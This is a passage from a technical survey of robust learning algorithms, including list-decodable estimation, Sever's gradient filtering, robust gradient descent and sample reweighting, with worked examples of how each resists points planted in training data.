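The proof first compares the fitted vectors with w*. Suppose we replace every good example's vector with w*, leave the bad examples' vectors alone, and enlarge Y by w*w*ᵀ so that w* fits inside. This raises the penalty by λ‖w*‖², which is at most λr². The original solution was optimal, so

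Σ over good i of cᵢ(fᵢ(wᵢ) − fᵢ(w*)) ≤ λr².

The bad examples' losses are the same on both sides and cancel, however extreme they are.

The next step replaces the good examples' separate vectors with their weighted average, w_avg. By convexity, the increase in loss is at most the sum of cᵢ∇fᵢ(w_avg)·(w_avg − wᵢ). We can subtract the true mean gradient from each gradient without changing the sum, because the weighted deviations w_avg − wᵢ sum to zero. The sum is then an inner product between a matrix of centred gradients and a matrix of parameter vectors.

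The matrix Hölder inequality limits such a product to the spectral norm of one matrix times the trace norm of the other, where the trace norm is the sum of the singular values. By definition, the good gradients have a spectral norm of at most √(αn)·S. The ellipse limits the trace norm of the good vectors to √(αn·tr(Y)). Together these give

increase in loss ≤ αnS(√tr(Y) + r).

The spectral norm limits how much the gradients can align with the parameters, and the trace limits how much the parameters can vary. Moving from the good sample to the true distribution adds at most 2αnrS.

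It remains to show that the trace becomes small without too much damage to the good examples. The averaged vectors w̃ᵢ all fit in an ellipse of trace at most 2r²/α. Since the algorithm chose a larger ellipse, the losses must have fallen by at least λ times the extra trace, so λ(tr(Y) − 2r²/α) ≤ Σcᵢzᵢ. Because w_avg is one of the averages available to each good example, the inequality above also limits the good examples' total score. With λ = √(8α)·nS/r, the good examples therefore account for at most a fraction α/2 of the total score whenever the trace exceeds 6r²/α.

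Each point loses weight in proportion to cᵢzᵢ, so the good points account for at most α/2 of the weight lost in each round. With 1,000 points, of which 100 are good, this limit is 5%. Even if the algorithm removed all 1,000 units of weight, the good points would lose at most 50 of their 100 units, so they keep at least half their weight. The process ends within n rounds because each round removes at least one point.

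At that stage the errors add up to at most 9√α·nrS. Dividing by the surviving good weight, at least αn/2, gives 18Sr/√α.

### From the ellipse to an answer

The point w_avg has a small loss, but the learner can't compute it without knowing which examples are good. If every example's loss is strongly convex with constant κ, clustering solves this problem. Most of the good examples' vectors then lie close to w*, so the learner can divide all the vectors into clusters and rerun the algorithm on each with a smaller radius.

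Ordinary clustering might split the good vectors, so Charikar and colleagues use random partitions. They pick a random point, cut out a ball of random radius around it, and repeat until no points are left. With suitable radii, the good vectors stay together with probability 7/8. The learner tries many partitions and gives each example a vector close to the ones it received in at least half of the runs.

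The radius halves each time, until the size of the original region no longer matters. The final list contains the centres of separate balls that each hold nearly αn vectors, so it has only about 1/α entries. One of them is within a constant times

(S/κ)·√(log(2/α)/α)

of w*. The constant grows as we require the list to be closer to 1/α in length.

For mean estimation, this gives an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α), close to what the exponential search achieved. It can also separate mixtures of several populations by treating one population as the good data and everything else as bad, provided the populations' means are about σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors. With k populations of equal size, this matches the σ√k separation that the best efficient methods of the time needed, even though those methods assumed few or no corrupted points.

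Requiring every loss to be strongly convex is demanding, and linear regression fails the condition because the squared error on one example does not change when w moves perpendicular to that example's input. The semi-verified model can help in such cases. If the loss depends on w only through w·x, and changes no faster than w·x does, one checked example may be enough. The learner minimises the loss on that example over the ellipse, and the excess loss is again of order Sr/√α, plus a term for the randomness in drawing the example. If the learner searched the whole ball instead, √d would replace the factor 1/√α. For α = 10% and d = 10,000, this would raise the factor from about 3.2 to 100.

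### What no method can avoid, and what this one costs

Charikar and colleagues show that S cannot be replaced with the average spread over all directions, which can be much smaller than the largest, even when the good data is Gaussian. In their construction, the full data set looks like one wide Gaussian, and the good part could be any of many narrower Gaussians with different means. Let σₖ be the kth largest standard deviation of the wide Gaussian. With α = 10%, any list of up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ candidates misses the true mean by at least 0.32σₖ at least half the time. In the semi-verified model, the same accuracy requires at least (k − 2)/log₂(1/α) checked examples, or about 30 for k = 102.

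This lower bound grows only like √log(1/α) as α shrinks, while the algorithm's error grows like 1/√α. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) showed that 1/√α is the best possible rate if we know only that the good data has bounded variance. With bounded kth moments the best rate is α^(−1/k), and for Gaussians with known covariance it is √log(1/α). At α = 1%, ignoring constants, these rates give 10 for bounded variance, 3.2 for bounded fourth moments and 2.1 for Gaussians.

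No method that looks only at variances can do better than 1/√α, even on Gaussian data. Suppose that along some direction the good 1% of the data has variance 1, and the other 99% all have the same value, 10 units from the good mean. The overall variance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1, the same as for clean data, so the spectral norm looks normal even though the overall mean is 9.9 units from the good one.

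The ellipse algorithm also requires a lot of computation. With 100,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, the semidefinite program has a billion unknowns in the vectors wᵢ and another 50 million in Y, and the algorithm may have to solve it many times. It also needs values for S, r and α. Underestimating α is safe but weakens the guarantee.

The error bound also does not vanish as α approaches 1, and is still 18Sr when all the data is good. For mean estimation with 1% bad data, the bound is still a constant times σ, whereas resilience limits the error to about 0.2σ. The method suits data that is mostly bad. The next section covers Sever, which suits data that is mostly good.

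### Later work on list-decodable learning

Most of the later work is on estimating means, which it does without the semidefinite program. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart replaced the program with eigenvector computations. When most points are bad, the data may form several clusters along a direction, with no sign of which is genuine. Their "multifilter" therefore splits the data into several overlapping subsets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original data.

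*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) gives a method that achieves the optimal error up to constants, for data with bounded variance, in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) uses a similarly fast method to cluster well-separated mixtures, the first improvement in running time for that problem in nearly two decades.

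Better accuracy requires stronger assumptions or more computation. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use polynomials of degree k instead of projections and reach an error of about α^(−1/(2k)), but the running time grows exponentially with k. They also prove that a broad class of algorithms, those that use the data only through estimated averages, cannot avoid this kind of trade-off.

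A longer list can also improve accuracy. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that for Gaussians with identity covariance, a list of size exp(O(log²(1/α)/η²)), independent of the dimension, can contain a candidate within any chosen distance η of the mean. This is compatible with the lower bound of Charikar and colleagues, because their construction uses Gaussians with different covariances, which the learner doesn't know.

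*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) studies a generalisation of the spectral norm. The 2 → q norm of a matrix X is the largest q-norm of Xv over unit vectors v, where the q-norm is found by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power q, summing the results and taking the qth root. For q = 2 it is the spectral norm, and for q = ∞ it is the length of the longest row. For values of q in between, the norm gives more weight to rare, extreme projections than the variance does, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

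Hopkins and Tiegel approximate them in polynomial time, to within a factor of d^(1/4 − 1/(2q)) for even q. For good data with bounded qth moments, this gives a list-decoding error of order d^(1/4 − 1/(2q))/α^(2/q). With q = 6, that improves on 1/√α only when α is below 1/d, so in 10,000 dimensions it helps only if fewer than one point in 10,000 is good.

Regression remains much harder than mean estimation. An algorithm in *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (Ivkov and Kothari, 2022) also solves list-decodable regression. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension, but the exponent grows as a power of 1/α. According to *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), algorithms that rely on estimated averages cannot avoid an exponential dependence on 1/α. That paper studies a setting that may be easier, in which the data arrives in batches, each from a single source.

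## How does filtering by gradients find and remove harmful points?

When most of the data is good, a learner can find a single accurate answer without solving a semidefinite program. Sever, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, needs only an ordinary training procedure and one singular-vector computation per round. It trains a model on all the data, finds examples whose gradients have large components along a common direction, removes some of them and trains again.

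### The algorithm

Sever takes the training examples, a learner and a number σ. The learner can be any procedure that ends at an approximate critical point of the average loss on the examples it receives. A least-squares solver qualifies, and so does stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using a few random examples at a time. In this section, σ is an upper bound on the gradient spread of the good examples alone. Each round goes as follows:

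1. Fit the model to the remaining examples, which gives parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient of each remaining example at w and subtract the mean gradient. The results are the rows of the gradient matrix G.
3. Find the top singular direction v of G.
4. Give each example an outlier score τᵢ, the squared component of its centred gradient along v.
5. If the average score is at most cσ², where c is a constant, stop and return w.
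6. Otherwise, draw a threshold T uniformly between 0 and the highest score, remove every example that scores T or more, and go back to step 1.

The average score equals the squared gradient spread of the remaining examples, so step 5 checks whether they vary much more than good data should. The proof uses c = 12. The printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof needs the average score and σ². Each round either stops the algorithm or removes at least the highest-scoring example, so there are at most n rounds.

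In the earlier 100-point example, ten planted points drag the slope from 1 to 0. At that fit, the gradients are −1 for the ninety honest points and 9 for the planted ones, so the scores are 1 and 81. The honest gradients are all equal, so σ can be 0, and the average score of 9 fails the test. With probability 80/81, the threshold is above 1 and the round removes exactly the ten planted points. The next fit then has a slope of 1 and every gradient is zero, so the algorithm stops. With probability 1/81, the round removes all 100 points, so the guarantee for Sever can only hold with high probability.

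Refitting between rounds matters because the scores depend on the current parameters. Some classifiers use the hinge loss, which is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. A planted example that the current model classifies this well has a zero gradient, so it doesn't affect the current fit and usually gets a low score. Once the filter removes other planted examples, refitting may move the boundary and leave this one on the wrong side, and its score rises only then.

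### The filter behind it

Steps 2 to 6 come from an algorithm for estimating a mean. With the mean-estimation loss from the previous section, each centred gradient is a data point's deviation from the sample mean with its sign reversed. Sever therefore projects the data onto its direction of greatest variance and removes points that lie far from the mean along that direction.

Diakonikolas and Kane trace this kind of projection to work by Klivans, Long and Servedio on learning linear classifiers from partly malicious data. That method removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. To avoid this growth, a filter has to be allowed to remove some good points, as long as it removes more bad ones. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced such a filter. In one of its proofs, each pass reduces the mismatch between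 the current data and the good data by at least 2ε/d.

For Gaussian data, a filter can find a distance along v beyond which there are too many points for a Gaussian, and remove those points. This doesn't work if we know only that the good data has bounded variance. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem by drawing the threshold at random. With probability at least 9/10, the resulting estimate is within a constant times σ√ε of the true mean. Sever uses essentially this version of the filter.

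The same 2017 paper tested filters on data with 10% noise in 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the sample mean, the geometric median and several other methods grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean points. But in many realistic cases, a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers because the constants in its thresholds were too conservative.

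Another test used genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, whose two main directions of variation resemble a map of Europe. Adding a small number of noise points ruined the map, and a related filter for covariances mostly restored it. The filter also removed some genuine data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data set were from Turkey. A point gets a high score for being unusual in a direction of high variance, whether it is an error or comes from a member of a small minority.

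### Why the threshold is random

A filter that always removed the highest-scoring points might remove only good ones. Suppose there are 10,000 gradients. Along v, 9,899 good ones have components near 0, one good one has a component of 90, and 100 planted ones have components of 40. The variance of the good gradients is about 0.8, so σ = 1 is a valid bound. The average score is about 17, above the limit of 12. The good gradient at 90 has the highest score, about 8,000, while each planted one scores about 1,570.

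A random threshold removes each point with probability τᵢ/τ_max, where τᵢ is the point's score and τ_max is the highest score. The threshold always removes the good outlier, and about one time in five it also removes all 100 planted points. On average, the round removes about twenty planted points and one good one. If the planted points survive, they have the highest scores in the next round, which removes them.

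The expected number of points that a round removes from any group is proportional to the group's total score. This is true even if we remove each point independently with probability τᵢ/τ_max instead of using one threshold. Diakonikolas and Kane note that independent removal makes the outcome less variable, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of bad points. A single threshold tends to remove many points at once, so the filter needs fewer rounds. We can also remove part of each point's weight, as the next section describes.

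### Why the bad points have the larger total score

Suppose that the average score is above 12σ² and that at least two-thirds of the data remains. Let D be the distance along v between the mean gradient of the remaining good points and the mean gradient of all remaining points. The average score of the remaining good points is their variance along v plus D². Deleting a third of a data set can raise its variance by a factor of at most 1.5, so with some slack, this average is at most 2σ² + D².

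If D is at most 2σ, this is at most 6σ², or half the overall average. The good points then account for at most half of the total score, so the bad points account for at least half.

If D is greater than 2σ, the bad points must lie further out on the other side of the overall mean to balance the good ones. With m bad points and km good ones, the mean of the bad points is kD from the overall mean, so their total score is at least mk²D². The total for the good points is at most km(2σ² + D²), which is less than 1.5kmD². When k is at least 2, the bad points again have the larger total.

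So as long as the variance is too high, each round removes on average at least as many bad points as good ones. This means that the number of bad points still in the data plus the number of good points removed so far is a supermartingale: its expected value never rises from one round to the next. This total starts at no more than εn.

A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is another example. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1/10 chance of ever reaching $10, because otherwise the average outcome would be more than $1. By the same reasoning, the count has at least a 9/10 chance of staying at or below 10εn throughout the run. With 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, the count starts at 100 or less and probably never exceeds 1,000.

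In that case, the algorithm removes at most εn bad points and 10εn good ones, or 11εn in total. The argument about scores requires two-thirds of the data to remain, so with these constants the proof holds for ε up to about 3%.

The proof allows filtering to remove far more good data than we would usually expect it to. In the earlier example with 100,000 gradients in 10,000 dimensions, each of the 1,000 planted gradients scores about 9,800, while the highest good score is about 30. A single round removes all the planted gradients, and about 99.7% of the time it removes no good ones.

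### What the final test guarantees

When Sever stops, the average score is at most 12σ², so the remaining gradients have a spread of at most 3.5σ. The deletion inequality then limits how far their mean can be from the mean gradient of the good data.

After filtering, at most εn bad points remain, and deleting them would shift the mean gradient of the remaining data by at most about 3.5σ√ε. The filter also removes at most 10εn good points, and deleting these from the full set of good points shifts that set's mean gradient by at most about 3.2σ√ε. Both deletions leave the same set, the good points that survived the filter, so the mean gradient of the filtered data is within about 6.7σ√ε of the mean gradient of all the good points.

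The theorem also assumes enough data for the mean gradient of the good examples to be within σ√ε of the gradient of the expected loss f̄. For ε = 1%, the errors add up to at most about 0.8σ, four times the 0.2σ that an exhaustive search for a resilient subset would guarantee.

The learner stopped at w, so the mean gradient of the remaining data has norm at most γ, the learner's tolerance. The gradient of f̄ at w therefore has norm at most γ plus a constant times σ√ε. This is the main theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It holds with probability at least 9/10, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

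### From a small gradient to a good model

If the expected loss is convex, it lies above its tangent at w. The excess loss at w is then at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the best parameters w*. Strong convexity again limits the distance itself as well. Up to constant factors, the guarantees are:

| Expected loss | Guarantee for the parameters that Sever returns |
|---|---|
| Convex or not | Gradient of f̄ at most γ + σ√ε |
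| Convex, with all permitted parameters within r of the origin | Excess loss at most r(γ + σ√ε) |
| Strongly convex with constant κ | Excess loss at most (γ² + σ²ε)/κ and distance from w* at most (γ + σ√ε)/κ |

Linear regression is harder because the gradient spread grows with distance from w*. For the loss (y − w·x)², with noise of variance s² and inputs whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, the squared spread is at most 4s² + 4C‖w − w*‖², where C is a bound on the inputs' fourth moments. If the search begins in a large region, a σ valid throughout it would be too large to be useful.

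Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore let the bound grow with distance, as σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖, and run Sever several times. The first run uses a large σ and finds a rough answer. The next searches a smaller ball around that answer, where a smaller σ is valid. Each run at least halves the radius until it is a constant times (γ + σ₀√ε)/κ, so the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the original radius. For the radius to shrink, κ must be at least a constant times σ₁√ε. With noise of variance 1 and κ of constant size, the final coefficients are within order √ε of the true ones.

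The results for classification are weaker. The hinge and logistic losses are not strongly convex and don't naturally limit the size of the parameters, so the search is restricted to a ball of radius r = ε^(−1/4). For the hinge loss, this restriction raises the minimum loss by at most order ε^(1/4), provided that few inputs lie close to any one hyperplane. The error within the ball, r√ε, is also of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, that is 0.32 before constants, whereas setting all parameters to zero gives a hinge loss of 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the constants are small.

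### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that a single fixed set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples has gradient spread at most σ at every permitted parameter value. This excludes data with such heavy tails that the gradients have no finite variance. It also excludes problems in which different examples have extreme gradients at different parameter values, so that no single set is good everywhere. Sever needs a single set because it never restores an example it has removed.

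This assumption can be difficult to check even for standard models. Diakonikolas and colleagues could not easily show that it holds for classification with a reasonable amount of data. They instead used a condition that requires the mean gradient to be accurate only at w*, and the average losses to be accurate elsewhere.

A single σ must also cover every direction. Suppose the good gradients have a spread of 10 along one direction and 1 along all others. Then σ must be 10, and the filter accepts variances of up to 1,200 in any direction. Planted points that make up 1% of the data can then shift the mean gradient by about 3.5 along a direction where the good gradients have a spread of only 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often has a few large singular values and many small ones, and list this as something to improve.

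The user also has to know σ. If the user sets it too high, the filter leaves more planted points in the data. If it is too low, clean data can fail the test, and the filter keeps removing good points. For example, if the gradients are normally distributed along a single direction and σ is set to a tenth of its true value, the filter can't stop until it has removed more than half of the data. The version of Sever in the experiments doesn't need σ because it removes a fixed share of the points for a fixed number of rounds, but the user has to choose that share instead.

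Finally, ε must be below some constant. The algorithm doesn't take ε as an input, but the proof works only if the good points far outnumber the bad ones. When most of the data is bad, the good points can have the higher scores, and the filter may remove them first.

### Making every training step robust

Sever runs the learner to completion before it filters. A simpler design protects every step of training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short distance against the mean gradient. It uses nothing else from the data, so we can replace that mean with a robust estimate. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach independently, and Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse a version of it in an appendix.

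Even a robust gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors don't build up. Suppose the estimate is off by at most α‖w − w*‖ + β, and the curvature of the expected loss is between κ and L in every direction. Prasad and colleagues show that, with a step size of 2/(L + κ), each step multiplies the distance to w* by at most (L − κ + 2α)/(L + κ) and adds at most 2β/(L + κ). If α < κ, the multiplier is below 1 and the distance settles at or below β/(κ − α). For example, with κ = 1, L = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.6. Starting at distance 100, gradient descent is within 0.13 of w* after 20 steps, and the bound approaches 0.125 with more steps.

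To estimate the gradient, Prasad and colleagues adapt a method by Lai, Rao and Vempala. After removing extreme gradients, the method splits the space in half, separating the directions of greatest variance from the rest. In the low-variance half, the outliers can't have moved the mean far, so the plain average is good enough. The method then splits the high-variance half in the same way until only one direction is left, which takes ten halvings for 1,024 parameters. The error is of order σ√(ε log d), so in 10,000 dimensions it has an extra factor of about 3 compared with filtering.

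In linear regression, the final error of robust gradient descent doesn't depend on the size of the true coefficients w*, because the gradients vary less as w approaches w*, until only the variation from noise is left. One could instead robustly estimate the average of the products xy once and solve for the coefficients, but the error would then grow with the size of w*, because the variance of xy does.

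Prasad and colleagues tried their method on photographs of 38 people's faces, each partly covered by ten square blocks. The task was to reconstruct the original by regression on 20 standard face patterns. With pixel values between 0 and 1, their method had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.13 for the best competing robust method. Fitting the same patterns to the uncovered images gave an error of 0.05. In simulated regressions, convergence slowed as contamination increased, and above a certain level the parameters stayed at their starting values.

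The theory of Prasad and colleagues assumes that the adversary only adds points, that the objective is strongly convex, and that the gradients have bounded fourth moments. It also assumes a fresh batch of data for each step, so each step in a run of 20 uses only a twentieth of the data. For regression, the tolerable contamination is proportional to (κ/L)², where κ is the smallest curvature and L is the largest. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the method tolerates a hundredth of the contamination it would with equal curvatures.

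The version in the appendix to *Sever* needs only bounded variance and works in the strong contamination model. It also makes a weaker assumption than Sever itself, since the good set can be different for each value of w. This is possible because it restarts with the full data set at every step. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) proves a related result that robust regression is possible if the gradients are resilient at every parameter value, though not necessarily with the smallest achievable error.

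The main disadvantage of robust estimation at every step is the amount of computation. Suppose training on 100,000 examples takes 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, each using one example. Robust estimation requires the gradients of all the examples at every step, or 10 billion gradients in total. In each round, Sever computes 100,000 gradients to train and another 100,000 to filter, so five rounds take one million. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that few passes of the filter remove anything if removed points stay out of the data, so filtering at every step is mostly wasted effort. Because Sever treats the learner as a black box, it can also use a fast existing solver for each problem.

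### Losses that are not convex

The main theorem doesn't require convexity, so it also applies to losses such as those of neural networks. But it guarantees only a small gradient, and a non-convex loss can have a zero gradient at a poor local minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Even without bad data, Sever requires its learner to find only an approximate critical point.

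Bad data can make this worse by turning a saddle point into a minimum of the training loss. Suppose that near the origin the average loss of the good examples is ½w₁² − ½w₂², so that moving along w₂ in either direction lowers it. An adversary plants examples with loss 100(w₁² + w₂²), which make up 1% of the data. The combined curvature along w₂ is then 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 200 = 1.01, so the origin becomes a minimum. The planted examples have zero gradients there, so they don't add to the gradient spread. If the learner ends at the origin and the good gradients pass the test, Sever returns the saddle point. The theorem still holds, because the true gradient is zero there.

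The planted examples do stand out in their second derivatives, since each has a curvature of 200 along w₂ while the good examples average −1. A second-order stationary point has a nearly zero gradient and no direction of strongly negative curvature, which rules out saddle points like this one. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method for finding approximate second-order stationary points in the strong contamination model. The method's accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension, but the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the dimension.

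Li and colleagues apply the method to low-rank matrix sensing, which means recovering a matrix with few independent rows from a set of linear measurements. The adversary may corrupt both the measurements and the descriptions of what each one measured. Under standard conditions on clean data, every second-order point here is a global minimum, so avoiding saddle points is enough to recover the matrix. For other non-convex losses, a second-order point may be a poor local minimum. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) also covers second-order points, as an application of robust mean estimation for streaming data.

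## Can points be given less weight instead of being removed?

In every round, a filter either keeps a point or removes it permanently, and it needs a random threshold so that it doesn't remove only good points. A gentler option is to keep every point and lower the weights of suspicious ones, as the ellipse algorithm for mostly bad data does. When most of the data is good, finding suitable weights is itself an optimisation problem.

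### The reweighting problem

Each gradient gᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted mean is g_w = Σwᵢgᵢ, and the weighted covariance is Σwᵢ(gᵢ − g_w)(gᵢ − g_w)ᵀ. The problem is to choose weights that minimize the spectral norm of this covariance, with no weight above 1/((1 − ε)n).

Without the cap, we could put all the weight on one point and get a variance of zero. The cap prevents this by requiring the weight to be spread over at least (1 − ε)n points. With 10,000 points and ε = 1%, no weight can exceed 1/9,900, only slightly more than the equal share of 1/10,000. Deleting 100 points and weighting the rest equally gives each remaining point exactly this maximum weight, so hard removal is a special case. Equal weights on the good points also meet the cap, and the good gradients have a spread of at most σ, so the smallest achievable norm is at most σ².

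Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, call this problem spectral sample reweighing. Its definition does not involve an adversary or a probability distribution.

### Why any weighting with a small norm will do

Suppose we have found weights for which the largest variance is s². We don't know which points are bad, but at most εn are, so the cap limits their total weight β to ε/(1 − ε). The identity behind the deletion inequality also holds for weighted points, and it implies that β(1 − β) times the squared gap between the weighted means of the bad and good points is at most s². Removing the bad points therefore moves the weighted mean by at most s√(β/(1 − β)), which is at most s√(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

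This leaves the good points with unequal weights. After we rescale these weights to add up to 1, none is above 1/((1 − 2ε)n). Such a weighting is a mixture of subsets that each leave out a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of the good points. By the deletion inequality, its mean is within σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) of the mean of all the good points. Adding the two shifts gives

‖g_w − mean of the good gradients‖ ≤ (s + σ)·√(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

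Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for any two distributions that mostly overlap. If s = σ and ε = 10%, the error is at most 0.71σ, the same bound as for an exhaustive search for a resilient subset. Some bad points may keep their full weight, but they can't move the mean far.

### A game between directions and weights

The norm is not a convex function of the weights. With two points and weight p on one of them, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2 and falls towards both ends. This happens because the mean moves when the weights change. If we measure deviations from a fixed centre c, the average squared deviation along a direction v is Σwᵢ(v·(gᵢ − c))², which is linear in the weights. Minimising its largest value over all directions is then a convex problem.

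Choosing the weights can also be treated as a two-player game. The first player picks a direction in which the weighted gradients vary a lot. The second player lowers the weights of the points whose gradients stick out in that direction, and then the first player picks again. A good strategy for the second player is the multiplicative-weights method, which cuts each point's weight by a fraction proportional to its latest score, a measure of how much its gradient sticks out in the chosen direction.

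In the version that Hopkins and colleagues analyse, each round recomputes the weighted mean and the top singular direction v, and gives each point the score τᵢ = (v·(gᵢ − g_w))². It then applies the update

wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 − τᵢ/(2ρ)),

where ρ is at least as large as any score that can occur. Finally, it multiplies all the weights by a common factor so that they add up to 1, holding at the cap any that would exceed it. After a set number of rounds, it returns the weights from the round with the smallest norm.

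We can try this on the earlier example of 100 points, in which 90 honest gradients are −1 and ten planted ones are 9. No two gradients are more than 10 apart, so we can take ρ = 100. With ε = 10%, the cap is 1/90, or about 0.0111. At first the mean is 0, and the scores are 1 for the honest points and 81 for the planted ones. The update multiplies the honest weights by 0.995 and the planted ones by 0.595, and rescaling then raises both. In the second round, the mean is −0.38 and the scores are 0.39 and 87.9.

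| | Weight of an honest point | Weight of a planted point | Total planted weight | Mean gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 10% | 0 | 9.0 |
| After round 1 | 0.0104 | 0.0062 | 6.2% | −0.38 | 5.8 |
| After round 2 | 0.0107 | 0.0036 | 3.6% | −0.64 | 3.5 |

From then on, the planted weight roughly halves each round. After eight rounds it is below 0.1%, and the mean gradient is almost exactly the honest value of −1.

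The proof that this works in general uses a standard result about multiplicative weights, called a regret bound. It compares the method's average loss with the loss of any fixed choice of weights. Here the loss in a round is the weighted average score, which equals the spectral norm, because v is the top singular direction. As the fixed choice, Hopkins and colleagues take a weighting that already has a small norm, such as equal weights on the good points. Over T rounds, this gives

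average norm ≤ 1.5 × (average score of the good points) + 2ρ·log(1/(1 − ε))/T.

The good points' average score is at most σ² plus the squared distance between their mean and the weighted mean, and the bound in the previous subsection limits that distance. The last term shrinks as T grows. After a simple pruning step removes extreme points, ρ is of order dσ²/ε, so a number of rounds proportional to d is enough. For ε up to 10%, the final norm is at most 60 times the smallest achievable one, which is a factor of 7.7 in the spread. This guarantee is looser than Sever's factor of 3.5, but the method can do much better than its bound, as in the example above.

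The same regret argument applies to plain gradient descent on the weights. Earlier work showed that descent needs at most about n²d⁴ steps, and Hopkins and colleagues reduce this to about nd². They also show that reweighting can estimate the mean of uncorrupted heavy-tailed data. The learner splits the data into groups, averages each group, and reweights the averages. This works because a point is a good centre for reweighting, up to constants, exactly when most of the averages lie close to it in every direction.

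### Scoring along many directions at once

An adversary can exploit a filter that checks only one direction per round by splitting the planted points among d perpendicular directions. The filter may then have to find those directions one at a time, which takes about d rounds. Scoring points by their distance from the mean would cover all directions at once, but it would miss planted points that are no further from the mean than the good ones.

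Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, combine the two approaches. If Σ is the covariance matrix, their score for point i is

τᵢ = (gᵢ − mean)ᵀ U (gᵢ − mean), where U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ).

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as Σ and turns each eigenvalue λ into e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace makes the eigenvalues of U add up to 1, so U is a mixture of directions with more weight on those with high variance. When α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches Sever's. U maximises α times the average variance over the mixture plus the mixture's entropy, which measures how widely it is spread over directions. The name comes from quantum physics, where the same kind of matrix describes a mixture of states.

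Suppose the gradients have 100 dimensions, with a variance of 10 along one direction, 9 along a second and about 1 along each of the rest. A planted point lies 10 units from the mean along the second direction. That distance is typical of a good point, and the planted point's score along the first direction is zero. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue and use α = 4. Here, that puts 23% of the mixture on the first direction, 15% on the second and 0.6% on each of the others. The planted point then scores about 15, compared with about 1 for a typical good point.

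Dong and colleagues refine these scores by adding up the covariances from earlier rounds, and then need only about log²d rounds. For d = 10,000 that is about 85, ignoring constant factors. The spectral norm falls by at least a quarter within each group of about log d rounds.

Dong and colleagues also tested the scores as a way of ranking outliers, using raw data instead of gradients. One test mixed word vectors from a Sherlock Holmes novel with vectors from Wikipedia articles, and another used small photographs, some of them with dead pixels. On these and on synthetic data, a wide range of α values separated outliers from the rest better than either extreme. But they first had to rescale the data so that the good points varied about equally in every direction, and for the real data sets they computed the rescaling from a separate clean sample.

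### Why descent does not get stuck

In a non-convex problem, descent can stop at a stationary point, where no small change to the weights lowers the norm, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues show that every stationary point of this problem is nearly optimal if ε is below 1/3.

Suppose descent has stopped at weights with largest variance s², and score the points along the corresponding top direction. Shifting weight towards the good points can't lower the average score, or descent would have continued. The current average score, s², is therefore at most the average score of the good points. That in turn is at most σ² plus the squared distance between the two means, so by the bound from earlier,

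s² ≤ σ² + (s + σ)²·ε/(1 − 2ε).

Subtracting σ² from both sides and dividing by s + σ leaves a linear inequality, with the solution

s ≤ σ·(1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε).

The spread at a stationary point is thus at most 1.29σ when ε = 10% and 7σ when ε = 30%. Zhu and colleagues show that the constant is exact.

At ε = 1/3, three points are enough for a counterexample. Two good points are at 0 and 1, and a planted one is at 1,000. No weight can exceed ½, and dropping the planted point gives the lowest variance, 0.25. But if descent starts with weight ½ on each of the points at 1 and 1,000, the mean is 500.5, and the point at 0 is the furthest from it. Giving that point any weight would increase the variance, so descent stays where it is, with a variance of almost 250,000.

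With equal starting weights, the mean is about 334 and the planted point has by far the highest score, so a suitable algorithm drops it first. Zhu and colleagues use this in a soft version of the filter, which starts from equal weights and multiplies each one by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, so the highest-scoring point's weight drops to zero in every round. The filter then rescales the weights without a cap. It works for any ε below the unavoidable limit of ½.

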